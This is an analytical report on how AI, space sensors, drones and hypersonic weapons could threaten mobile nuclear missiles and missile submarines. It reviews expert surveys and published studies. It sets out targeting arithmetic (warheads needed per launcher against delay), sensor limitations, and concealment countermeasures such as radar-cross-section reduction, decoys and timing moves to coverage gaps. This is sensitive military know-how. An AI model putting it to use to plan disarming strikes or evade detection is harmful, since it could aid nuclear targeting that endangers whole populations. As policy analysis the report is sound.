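|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid disarming strike on warning of attack | 68 | 24 | 14 | 62 | 24 |
| Surprise attack without notice | 56 | 14 | 9 | 47 | 19 |
| Disrupting targeting and analysis | 16 | 52 | 5 | 81 | 66 |
| Deceiving surveillance | 4 | 52 | 19 | 38 | 52 |
| Disrupting communications | 24 | 81 | 38 | 85 | 42 |

This survey separated the tasks, so it comes closer than the others to showing what each technology might contribute to a combination. Respondents saw hypersonic weapons as a means of striking, and cyber operations and AI mainly as ways to confuse or cut off the victim. Space technology was the only one that more than a third of them rated highly for every task. Satellites can help find targets, and an attack on the victim's satellites can deprive it of warning and communications.

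Ellison and colleagues say AI and cyber operations received low first-strike scores because they play a supporting role, and a physical attack still has to destroy the weapons. Favaro's surveillance scores show the same pattern. Both sets of scores call for caution, since a supporting technology may determine whether the physical attack can find its targets.

The samples are small, and the percentages are consistent with 25 answers about hypersonic weapons and 21 about each of the other technologies. If those counts are right, 17 people rated hypersonic weapons highly for a disarming strike and 13 rated space highly, so the gap between 68 and 62 per cent means very little. The gap between space and AI is more informative, at 13 people to five.

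Hypersonic weapons and attacks on satellites score high for impact in all three surveys, which is some reason to test combinations that include them. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Favaro led two of the surveys and specialists in this field read much of the same literature. If they share a mistaken belief, surveying more of them will not correct the error.

Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt of Erasmus University Rotterdam also published work on expert opinion in 2021. Favaro and colleagues cite it to support the view that the attitudes of politicians and military leaders will strongly influence how a technology affects stability. If so, expert rankings are an incomplete guide even when the experts understand the technology well, because decision-makers may see it differently.

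### Strategists who begin with the combination

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale University, fears that AI could help a military hunt for mobile missiles by combining information from mobile phones, cyber operations, drones and sensors in space. Only about a quarter of the respondents in the Hague survey rated AI highly for a disarming strike. This is compatible with Bracken's view, because the respondents were scoring AI by itself, while he is concerned about what it would add to many sources of data.

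Ellison and colleagues describe a similar danger. Groups of small satellites could gather over an area and follow vehicles on the ground, and AI on drones could alert commanders when launchers move. They also suggest that AI-assisted surveillance could make missile submarines easier to track, which would undermine confidence in the most secure part of several countries' forces. They don't estimate how often such a system would succeed.

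Ellison and colleagues are also sceptical about some of the alarm. In several private meetings, senior American officials could not name a specific Chinese AI programme behind their concern about stability. The researchers take seriously the argument that technology companies hoping to sell AI to the Pentagon have helped to inflate the threat. In their account, uncertainty about AI may do more damage than anything AI can yet do. Even an exaggerated fear can lead a government to build more weapons or put its forces on higher alert.

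### How fears differ between countries

Governments mostly fear technologies in which a rival is ahead or on which they themselves depend. Russia and China both argue that American missile defences undermine their ability to retaliate, and Favaro notes that both use this argument to justify modernising their arsenals. The defences would matter most after an American strike had destroyed much of the Russian or Chinese nuclear force, so the complaint is about the combination of strike weapons and missile defences.

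American concerns centre more on space. Respondents to the 2022 survey thought Russia and China could gain a great deal militarily by disrupting American satellites and the services that rely on them. They also expected Russia to invest in AI for information warfare, partly because it is cheaper than many alternatives.

China's position is harder to interpret. Ellison and colleagues report that Beijing regards arms control in these areas as part of an American effort to prevent its military rise. In September 2024 China declined to sign principles on military AI that about 60 countries endorsed in Seoul. But two months later it joined the United States in pledging that AI would not replace human control over nuclear weapons. Ellison and colleagues also found Chinese publications that warn about the same technologies as Western publications do. China's refusal to accept limits is therefore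 poor evidence that its experts are unconcerned.

SIPRI organised its workshops on AI and nuclear risk by region, with separate volumes on the Euro-Atlantic area, East Asia and South Asia. This approach is useful because the potential attacker differs by region. Pakistan worries mainly about India, whose sensors and weapons could threaten it even if they would pose little danger to Russia.

The survey results above do not show which combinations Indian and Pakistani experts fear most. Favaro and colleagues left out India and Pakistan, though they acknowledged that nuclear instability between the two would have serious consequences for the world. Ellison and colleagues included South Asian experts but combined their answers with everyone else's in these results.

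### Kroenig's objection

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that politics matters more than technology, and that the danger depends largely on which states gain an advantage and what they want to do with it. A new weapon may encourage a government that wants to take territory to attack, but the same weapon might discourage war if it belonged to a government that wanted to keep borders where they are.

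Kroenig's claim has considerable merit. British submarines could destroy American cities, yet the United States doesn't build up its forces out of fear of Britain, as it would if capability alone caused instability. Similarly, Stephen Meyer's 1984 study, which Favaro cites, contradicted the popular theory that technical ability drives countries to acquire nuclear weapons. None of the three surveys could properly test Kroenig's claim, because they all focused on what technologies could do, and the 2022 survey fixed the rival states in advance.

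The argument is less helpful when rivals disagree about who threatens whom. American officials may see their missile defences as protection against an aggressive state, while Chinese officials see them as preparation for aggression. Intentions can also change much faster than forces. A missile submarine may serve for decades, under leaders nobody could have foreseen when the government ordered it, so defence planners have reason to worry about a rival's capabilities even when relations are good.

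Once two hostile states are in a crisis, they already have a political motive to attack, and the number of weapons likely to survive matters far more. Kroenig's objection is therefore a strong reason to name the attacker and its aims before doing any calculations, but a weaker reason to ignore the results.

### Six combinations to test

Surveys can identify dangers that informed people take seriously and beliefs that might influence governments, but they cannot show whether a nuclear force would survive. None of these three included questions about the probability of tracking a launcher or the number of weapons left after an attack. Favaro and colleagues describe their findings as a record of expert perceptions, "not objective reality".

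The scores for missiles may deserve more trust than the scores for AI. Favaro and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, which found that forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020 had been fairly accurate overall, but more accurate for technologies with physical effects than for those that gather or process information. Other research has found expert predictions about AI unreliable. The first two surveys also date from 2021, and AI has advanced quickly since.

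The table lists six combinations that appear in the surveys or in strategists' work. Each is included because somebody has given a serious reason for concern about it, and they are not ranked.

| Combination | What each part would supply | Who fears it |
|---|---|---|
| Space sensors, drones, phone and cyber data, and AI, used against mobile launchers | Sensors and data suggest locations, drones keep watch, and AI combines the evidence | Bracken; Press; Ellison and colleagues |
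| Underwater sensors, uncrewed submersibles and AI, used against missile submarines | Sensors detect a submarine, submersibles follow it, and AI separates its signature from background noise | Press; Ellison and colleagues, who stress AI-assisted surveillance |
| Surveillance, drone swarms and fast non-nuclear weapons | Surveillance locates nuclear forces, swarms get through defences, and fast weapons arrive before the target moves | Trinkunas and Lin; many survey respondents, for hypersonic weapons |
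| A disarming strike backed by missile defence | The strike destroys most of the force, and interceptors or lasers stop the missiles that survive | The Russian and Chinese governments; some respondents to Favaro and colleagues |
| False or missing information together with fast weapons and cyber attack | Deepfakes, jamming and spoofing mislead leaders, while fast attacks leave them little time to check | Favaro |
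| Anti-satellite weapons and cyber attack during a conventional war | Both disable warning and communications that nuclear forces may also need | Ellison and colleagues; respondents to Favaro and colleagues, for anti-satellite weapons |

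## Tracking mobile missiles on land

Russia, China and North Korea all keep nuclear missiles on mobile launchers. To find them, an attacker could combine radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, with drones that watch an area for hours and software that compares the results. Tracking would probably be the weakest step in the attack, because the attacker can lose a launcher at any time between the first sighting and the arrival of a weapon.

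### What each sensor can detect

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that the two coincide for only about 30 per cent of hours over land. They checked a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that cameras could have observed all four at once for only 64 hours out of 8,760. An attacker who wants to locate a whole force at the same moment therefore needs radar as well.

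Radar satellites can either take images or detect movement. To take images, they use synthetic aperture radar. The satellite sends out pulses as it travels, and a computer combines the echoes into a picture as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Analysts can search the picture for a parked launcher, but the method works poorly on moving vehicles. Scanning a wider area also reduces the detail in the picture.

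Moving-target radar relies on the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when a vehicle moves towards or away from the radar. Software removes the echoes from the ground and shows an operator the moving vehicles as points on a map. A launcher disappears from the map if it stops or drives at right angles to the satellite's line of sight, because it is then getting neither closer nor farther away.

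The satellite's own speed makes movement on the ground hard to detect. *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (Congressional Budget Office, 2007) notes that from orbit the ground appears to move at about 24,000 kilometres an hour. The software has to distinguish a vehicle from ground that appears to move at almost the same speed.

| Sensor | What it detects best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite camera | Vehicles in the open by day | Anything at night or under cloud |
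| Imaging radar | Parked vehicles in the open, in most weather | Moving vehicles and those under cover |
| Moving-target radar | Vehicles driving towards or away from the satellite | Parked, very slow or crossing vehicles |
| Radio interception | Vehicles that transmit | Vehicles that stay silent |
| Drone | Activity in one area over many hours | Anything beyond air defences it cannot get past |

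An attacker would have to switch between these sensors as a launcher drove, stopped and drove again, and at each switch might lose the launcher or confuse it with another vehicle.

### How delay enlarges the search

A moving launcher could be anywhere in a circle whose area grows with the square of the time between the last reliable sighting and a weapon's arrival, so doubling that time quadruples the area.

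Launchers mostly stay on roads, which limits where they can be. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) uses China's average road density at the time, about 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre. It also uses an earlier study's estimate that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within about 2.9 kilometres, so each warhead could cover nearly six kilometres of road. The table applies these figures to a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour.

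| Delay | Distance travelled | Area | Roads in the area | Warheads to cover the roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 sq km | 0.2 km | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 3 km | 35 sq km | 6 km | about 1 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 sq km | 53 km | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 sq km | 214 km | 37 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,000 sq km | 855 km | 149 |

These are averages, and the local road network can change them a lot. On a single road with no junctions, a launcher that has been out of sight for 15 minutes must be within a 20-kilometre stretch, which four warheads could cover. In a dense network, the attacker would have to cover the whole circle the launcher could have reached, which would take about 19 warheads after 15 minutes and about 300 after an hour.

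Li assumed that American submarine missiles would take 14 minutes to arrive. He calculated that the United States would need two to four warheads for a launcher moving at 20 kilometres an hour, eight to 16 at 40, and 40 to 80 at 90, a speed he considered technically challenging for such a vehicle. He expected China to have about 20 of these launchers. The United States then had 1,632 deployed submarine warheads of this type, enough to target all 20 launchers with 80 warheads each. Li concluded that movement alone would not save the Chinese missiles if the United States knew where they were when it fired.

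Attacking 100 launchers moving at 40 kilometres an hour would take 800 to 1,600 warheads, a large share of the 3,700 available to the United States. The delay would also be longer than the flight time, because someone has to recognise the launcher, order the attack and aim the missile. An American analysis in 1988 found that the Air Force could cut the time to re-aim ten of its land-based missiles to just under 12 minutes. Adding 12 minutes to Li's 14 would raise the requirement from about eight warheads per launcher to about 28.

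### Why following is harder than finding

An attacker trying to disarm an opponent has to know where nearly all the launchers are at the same moment. Some will be in tunnels or sheds when the order to attack comes, so the attacker must have followed them there, perhaps days earlier. An unsigned research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) criticises both sides of the debate for neglecting this. It argues that they should ask whether a network of sensors can follow an entire force for days or weeks, in all weather, rather than whether one sensor can find one target.

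Small errors add up over a long period. Suppose one satellite hands over tracking of a moving launcher to the next every 13 minutes, and each handover has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the right vehicle. There are about 110 handovers in a day, so the chance of following the launcher all day without a mistake is about a third.

The attacker can also find a launcher again after losing it, and doing so quickly can matter as much as tracking it well. In this example, a track lasts about 22 hours on average. If finding a lost launcher takes five hours, about 19 of 100 launchers would be untracked at any moment. If it takes one hour, only four or five would be.

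This calculation assumes that the attacker loses track of launchers only by accident, but launcher crews would try to evade tracking. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so crews can hide while one is overhead and drive when none is. A 20-minute gap in coverage would let a launcher move 13 kilometres unobserved. The Stanton Foundation proposal describes how the attacker's uncertainty would grow with each gap, because a launcher that escapes tracking stays lost for as long as it can remain hidden.

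### Learning where launchers go

Analysts can reduce the search area by studying an opponent's forces in peacetime. A Soviet SS-25 missile and its launcher weighed more than 100 tons, so only certain roads could support them. Launchers also travel with other vehicles, such as a command post, a fuel tanker and guards, and all of these may use radios. In the table's example, searching every road after an hour's delay would mean covering 855 kilometres. If analysts knew that a unit nearly always used one of 30 prepared sites in that area, they could check those first.

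This advantage depends on crews keeping to their habits. If 20 out of 100 launchers went somewhere new in a war, even a perfect search of the known sites would miss them.

The United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers during the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody could confirm that they had destroyed a single one. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2015) argue that this was an unusually hard test of finding mobile missiles. They point out that the United States had hardly studied the Scud force before the war and did not know its hiding places. Scuds weighed less than half as much as the Soviet SS-25, and because they carried conventional warheads, American commanders were unwilling to risk much to find them. An attacker using nuclear weapons could also have struck launchers without locating them as precisely.

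Iraqi crews avoided radios and relied on landlines and couriers. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear force would do the same, because orders would arrive slowly and launchers would have to visit agreed meeting places. Leaders might also have to let local commanders decide when to fire. A government that feared losing its whole arsenal might still accept these serious drawbacks during a crisis.

The Cold War offers a better example of a sustained effort. In July 1985, President Reagan's administration ordered an urgent programme to threaten Soviet mobile missiles. According to an official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Meeting that minimum against 100 launchers would have left 25 to 50 able to retaliate. Such an attack might have reduced the damage to the United States, but it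 would not have been a disarming strike.

American agencies tried to locate launchers from their radio signals. Satellites could only narrow a transmitter's position to an area several kilometres across. Decoded messages were potentially more useful, since a crew might report the code name of the site it had reached. Once analysts had matched the name to a place, later reports using it would reveal the exact position. The United States also worked on a stealth drone that could circle over Soviet territory, but cancelled it after the Cold War.

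Long and Green believe that these efforts had some success against mobile missiles. Their evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because most of the record is still secret. For example, they cite two redacted pages in the official history and a Russian officer who was relying on Western press reports. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

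American sensors have improved greatly since 1991. Long and Green describe three advances:

- The RQ-170 stealth drone appears to carry video and radio-interception equipment. It flew undetected over Pakistan and Iran, although one crashed in Iran in 2011.
- A system first used in Iraq combines intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate a transmitter within moments.
- Ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks can detect passing vehicles by sound, vibration, heat or magnetism. Agents might also attach tracking devices to the vehicles themselves.

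Drones could drop ground sensors along likely routes, and operators could use the sensor data to decide where to send drones. This would be most useful against countries with weak air defences. Long and Green list North Korea and Pakistan among them. Reaching Chinese or Russian launchers is much harder. Long and Green suggested that drones might enter western China through Afghanistan and Pakistan, but American forces left Afghanistan in 2021.

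### What studies of space radar found

The Congressional Budget Office examined four possible constellations for a radar satellite programme that was due to begin launches in about 2015. Three used 40-square-metre antennas, with five, nine or 21 satellites, and the fourth had nine satellites with 100-square-metre antennas. With five satellites, a commander would wait about 45 minutes on average for an image detailed enough to show objects a metre across. With 21, the wait fell to less than seven minutes, during which a launcher could travel nearly five kilometres.

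Following a moving vehicle was harder. According to Fetter and Sankaran's summary of the study, the 21-satellite constellation could observe fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time under the most optimistic assumptions. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that all four designs would be impractical for tracking individual vehicles without help from other sensors. It estimated that the designs would cost between $25 billion and more than $90 billion over 20 years, in 2007 dollars.

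As a rough test, suppose that an attacker's chance of tracking a launcher equals the share of time the launcher is under observation. If each of the other four steps in the attack chain worked 99 per cent of the time, 36 to 62 of 100 launchers would survive. An attacker using radar alone would probably destroy fewer launchers, because it may not recognise one it has lost when coverage resumes. Drones and radio intercepts might help the attacker destroy more.

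Li examined how Chinese crews could avoid detection by a similar constellation of 21 satellites. They could choose roads with obstacles beside them. A row of three-storey buildings three metres from a launcher would block the radar's view whenever the satellite was less than about 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also could not detect movement almost directly below the satellite, so its chance of detecting the launcher would be less than about one in four. On a road lined with trees on both sides, it would have almost no chance.

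Turns would also interrupt tracking. A launcher moving at 20 kilometres an hour disappears from moving-target radar when its direction is within about seven degrees of a right angle to the radar's line of sight. On a straight road, the launcher would be lost for 36 to 100 seconds while it travelled a few hundred metres. If it disappeared at a busy junction, operators might not know which vehicle to follow afterwards.

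Crews could also make launchers reflect less radar energy back to a satellite, for example by covering them with a box whose flat sides direct the echoes elsewhere. Engineers measure this reflection as a radar cross-section, in square metres. Li calculated how many satellites of the same power would be needed to maintain coverage as the cross-section fell.

| Radar cross-section of the launcher | Satellites needed |
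|---|---|
| 10 sq m (no special measures) | 21 |
| 2 sq m | 50 |
| 0.2 sq m | 200 |
| 0.01 sq m (the theoretical limit for most directions) | 2,139 |

Long and Green object that Li considered only space radar and left out radio interception, stealth drones and ground sensors. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses his study to argue that mobile missiles are safe. But the other sensors would have to cover the places and times that the radar missed, and few may be able to do that at night or in cloud over a well-defended country.

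Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Hide and Seek* (2021), analysed the problem in more detail. MacDonald designed a set of satellite constellations and tested them with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a scenario many times with random variations and counts the outcomes. He also modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location would grow, and how many weapons the attacker would need to cover the resulting area. He then simulated attacks on two opponents, one about as strong as the attacker and one weaker.

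MacDonald found that tracking would require 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. He also found several effective countermeasures that were either cheap or already available. He concluded that space radar was unlikely to threaten the survival of mobile missiles enough to disrupt strategic stability.

Lieber and Press's more worrying results are for North Korea's roads, which are a favourable case for the attacker because China has about 80 times as much territory. A small country is much easier to watch with drones, which can stay over or near it. But satellites in low orbits circle the whole planet, so a small constellation leaves gaps over North Korea too. The Stanton Foundation proposal argues that Lieber and Press paid too little attention to gaps lasting tens of minutes, and so probably underestimated the number of satellites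 needed. Observing most of a road network at some point in the day is also much easier than following every launcher that uses it.

### Satellites and costs in 2026

The United States is building a system for tracking ground vehicles from space. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has put nearly 200 small satellites in orbit since 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. Officials describe them as a foundation for tracking moving targets, but they carry various kinds of equipment, including communications and imaging systems, and not all are tracking satellites. After an interview with a Space Force general, Breaking Defense (2025) clarified that satellites due for launch within the following year could "enable" ground tracking but were not built for it.

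Everstine reported in *U.S. Space Force, NRO To Field Space-Based GMTI In 2027* that officials expected the first real ground-tracking capability as early as 2027. By September 2026 the Space Force had set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*. The United States can photograph suspected launcher sites much more often than it could a few years ago, but it is only beginning to develop the ability to follow launchers between sites. The number of satellites in orbit is a poor measure of that ability because it includes satellites that do other jobs.

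Spending is rising quickly. The Space Force requested more than $1 billion for fiscal year 2026 to develop ground-tracking satellites. Congress reduced this to $719 million but moved some of the money towards buying satellites, as Defense Daily reported in *Space GMTI Partially Moves To Procurement Funding Account*. The 2027 request was for more than $8 billion, according to ISS Tracker's *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit*, but that figure also covers satellites for tracking aircraft.

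Less is public about China's capabilities. Fetter and Sankaran reported in 2024 that China had launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting. Bracken thought in 2020 that China mainly wanted to track ships and aircraft. If China could track vehicles, that would concern Russia and India, which have mobile missiles, more than the United States, whose land-based missiles are all in silos.

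Falling launch costs do not by themselves overturn MacDonald's estimate. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. If 50 radar satellites weighed five tonnes each, launching them would cost about $16 billion at the Shuttle's price and less than $400 million at the Falcon Heavy's. The saving is only about 5 per cent of the cost of a $300 billion system. The Falcon Heavy was also already flying when MacDonald wrote.

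Cheaper satellites could make more difference. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, while each additional large satellite in the 2007 study would have cost about $1 billion. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a small satellite can search only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit. Matching 50 large satellites would therefore take about 5,000 small ones, costing $25 billion to $50 billion, compared with $50 billion for the large ones. If mass production reduced the price to $1 million each, 5,000 would cost $5 billion, plus about $640 million for launch. SpaceX already builds its much simpler Starlink communications satellites for about $250,000 each.

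Slow vehicles are easier to detect with a large antenna, so small satellites are less suited to the task. The Congressional Budget Office found that even a 40-square-metre antenna would need nearly perfect signal processing to detect vehicles moving at less than about 32 kilometres an hour. Better software may help. In a demonstration, Canada's RADARSAT-2, which has a 20-square-metre antenna, detected cars moving at only eight kilometres an hour.

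MacDonald's cost estimate is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2021, especially for a country that can spend billions of dollars a year on tracking missiles. His findings about countermeasures hold up better. Thousands of satellites would leave shorter gaps in coverage and view each road from more angles, so tricks that depend on a satellite's position would work less often. But the extra satellites would not help much in finding launchers that are in tunnels, under trees or disguised as something else.

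### Pattern analysis against deception

In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) describes how the AI-assisted search he fears would rely on repeated "touchpoints", which are brief contacts with the target through phones, security cameras, hacked computers, informers, drones and satellites. AI would also decide where to look next. During the Cold War, by contrast, satellites passed overhead only occasionally and agents rarely reported.

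Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares tracking mobile missiles to the way car insurers monitor driving through phone apps. An app records speed, braking and routes, and software turns these into a pattern of behaviour from which the insurer can tell whether the customer or a teenage child is driving. Bracken argues that armed forces can use similar methods to recognise and follow military targets.

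Combining data from several sources can eliminate most false detections. Suppose 100 launchers are on the roads among 200,000 similar-looking lorries. A sensor that recognises 99 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lorries would produce about 99 correct detections and 2,000 false ones. If a second, equally accurate sensor checked all of these, and its errors were unrelated to the first sensor's, about 98 launchers and 20 lorries would remain. That is few enough targets for an attacker to strike nearly all of them.

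The side hiding its missiles would try to defeat cameras and imaging radar at the same time. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked the same from outside as an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same. Fetter and Sankaran say that analysts could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. A disguise like this would defeat both sensors, so the second would add very little.

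Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can help the hiding side as well as the searching side. The hiding side can use it to create signals that an opponent's software will misinterpret. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of AI-generated radio traffic. They think a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one, which would make radio interception much less useful.

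Decoys also use up weapons. If 100 launchers travelled among 900 convincing decoys and the attacker needed eight warheads to cover each vehicle's possible positions, attacking all 1,000 vehicles would take 8,000 warheads. An attacker who could cover only 300 of the vehicles would destroy about 30 real launchers on average.

The main weakness of the insurance comparison is that a nuclear attacker would have less reliable data than an insurer. A driver installs the app willingly and uses the car nearly every day. Missile crews try to hide their positions, and Bracken himself notes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. Software trained on peacetime exercises might therefore perform badly in a crisis. Crews could also save their best decoys and disguises for a war, so the attacker could not test its software against them beforehand.

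Deception fails if the attacker learns which vehicles are real. An informer in the missile force or a hacked maintenance network could reveal this, and better camouflage would not help. Bracken rightly stresses these sources, which most studies of satellites leave out. A government assessing its own mobile force should examine the security of its communications and personnel as closely as what satellites can photograph.

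### Which mobile forces are most exposed

Large countries with good air defences have the safest mobile launchers, provided the launchers have already left their bases and their crews are well trained in hiding. No public evidence suggests that the United States could follow nearly all Russian or Chinese launchers for days at a time. North Korea's launchers are less safe because drones could watch a much larger share of its territory and its air defences are weaker. Bracken thinks that North Korea and Pakistan have been slow to recognise how far tracking has improved. Even so, an attacker would need to be very confident, and estimates of how many launchers North Korea has are highly uncertain.

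Mobile launchers are much easier to target at their bases than in hiding. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites able to detect preparations for dispersal could tempt an attacker to strike before the launchers leave, even if nobody could track them afterwards. A force that usually stays at its bases could therefore become more vulnerable well before it is practical to track launchers in the field.

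China might also respond to a threat that does not yet exist. Li recommended that it move a few missiles at a time during peacetime, in cloudy weather, and keep the warheads elsewhere until needed. This would reduce the risk of accidents and theft. He feared that if Chinese leaders came to believe American claims about persistent tracking, true or not, they might put warheads on missiles that were on the road.

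## Detecting and trailing missile submarines

Missile submarines at sea are harder to find than mobile launchers because light and radio waves, which reveal vehicles on land, fade quickly in seawater. Some strategists fear that underwater drones, seabed sensors, satellites and automated sonar analysis could together let an attacker follow every submarine a rival has at sea and sink them all before they fire. Public evidence suggests that no country could do this to a large fleet in the open ocean. The risk is higher near ports and in straits, and for countries that usually have only one submarine on patrol.

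### How navies find submarines by sound

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to listen for a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener, but a single set of hydrophones usually shows only the direction of a sound, not the distance to its source. Active sonar sends out a pulse, and the time the echo takes to return shows the distance. However, a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it has a chance to turn away.

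Sound travels a long way in water, but differences in temperature, pressure and salinity bend its path. Waves, marine life and ships add background noise. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes measurements off the Chinese island of Hainan in which a small change in direction changed sound loss by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in energy. In the deep central South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. A sonar that works well in one place and season may therefore work badly in another.

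Submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. Warmer seas may help them hide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that climate change is reducing the range of underwater acoustic detection in most of the areas it examined.

Detecting a submarine means deciding that its signal is present among the noise. Locating it means working out its position precisely enough to aim a weapon, and trailing it means following it closely for days or weeks. As with mobile launchers, an attacker planning a disarming strike has to know where nearly all of the submarines are at once. A navy that detects one submarine on Monday and another on Thursday doesn't have that knowledge, because by Thursday the first could be hundreds of kilometres away.

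The United States came close to this during the Cold War, when its attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, trailed noisier Soviet boats. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the navy "could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Lieber and Press used this kind of evidence to argue that submarines can become vulnerable. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China, because their submarines have become quieter.

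### What new sensors could add

The most direct recent test of these fears is *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* by Eli Sanchez (2026), a nuclear engineer by training. Sanchez examined the technologies that appear most often in the debate and concluded that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. An earlier presentation of the research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, describes the method as a broad survey with order-of-magnitude analyses, which are accurate to about a factor of ten. Such calculations cannot predict a sensor's exact range, but they can show that a proposal falls so far short that a more precise calculation would not change the conclusion.

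| Technology | Sanchez's judgement |
|---|---|
| Quantum sensors | No meaningful improvement, because they do not address what limits detection now |
| Advanced acoustic sensors | No meaningful improvement, for the same reason |
| Space-based sensors | Would need advances far beyond what seems plausible |
| Laser detection | Would need advances far beyond what seems plausible |
| AI applied to passive sonar | The most promising approach, but the gains so far are evolutionary |

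David Stupples (2025), an electronic engineer at City St George's, University of London, is much more optimistic about the same sensors. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and Stupples argues that quantum magnetometers could in theory detect this from tens of kilometres away. But the distortion weakens with the cube of distance. Stefanick puts the range of magnetic detection at about one kilometre. At six kilometres, the range some people claim for quantum sensors, the signal would be 216 times weaker than at one kilometre, and at 20 kilometres 8,000 times weaker. A sensor able to detect such a faint signal would also pick up natural variations in the field, and a decoy could easily fool it.

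Radar satellites might detect a submarine's wake, which can disturb the surface some distance behind the hull. Both superpowers began studying this effect in the 1970s. But in Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection fell sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites could detect them reliably without producing too many false alarms.

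A laser on a satellite could in principle detect light reflected from a submarine's hull. China has proposed a scientific mission called Guanlan that would use lasers to study the upper ocean, and its designers described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Stefanick estimates that each laser pulse would need about one joule of energy. A satellite travels about 7,000 metres a second, so hitting a ten-metre-wide hull three times would take roughly 2,000 pulses a second and a two-kilowatt laser. Such a laser would search only a single narrow line. Searching a strip ten kilometres wide, with lines ten metres apart, would take 1,000 times as much power, or about two megawatts. Clouds would still block the laser, and they cover 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

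More sensitive hydrophones also pick up more background noise, which usually limits the detection of quiet submarines. Stupples suggests that the optical fibres in ordinary internet cables could detect the vibrations of a passing submarine. *A new off-grid fiber-optic system spots underwater targets 100km out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a Dutch fibre-optic sensor that can reportedly detect an oil tanker at about 100 km. But a loaded tanker is among the loudest things at sea, so the test is weak evidence that the sensor could detect a submarine designed to be quiet.

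AI can help with passive sonar by learning to separate a submarine's faint sounds from background noise. When sound spreads evenly in all directions, doubling the range means recognising a signal about a quarter as strong. In ocean layers that trap sound, the signal falls by only about half. According to Stefanick, the published algorithms still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and the best ones combine AI with older methods based on ocean physics. He expects AI to help most with fixed sensors in waters near home, where a navy can collect years of recordings.

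Sanchez's conclusion about AI relies on unclassified research, and AI has improved quickly in other fields. Navies may have better algorithms than they have published. But an algorithm cannot recover a sound that never reached the hydrophone, so improving the algorithms without improving the sensors would help only up to a point.

### The case for transparent oceans

Stupples's argument depends mainly on using many sensors together. He imagines hundreds of uncrewed ships sharing data with satellites, seabed cables and underwater drones. AI would work continuously, combining signals that mean little separately and learning to predict where submarines go. He suggests that by the 2030s the oceans "may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar", though he calls this vision technically ambitious.

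Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, is more worried about trailing. Small, slow drones are hard for a submarine to detect with passive sonar, and using active sonar would reveal the submarine's own position. Designers can also update drones much faster than submarines, which take many years to build. Baker acknowledges that drones still need better power supplies and sonar, but says the United States should assume they will eventually be able to track its submarines. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues similarly warned in a 2020 Australian study, *Transparent Oceans?*, that it may become impossible to counter all the new means of detection. They thought the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s.

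Trials have shown that uncrewed vessels can follow submarines. Stupples points out that the US Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed surface ship, has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods without human help. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* describes SHARK, an underwater drone sponsored by the US military and designed to detect and track quiet submarines with active sonar.

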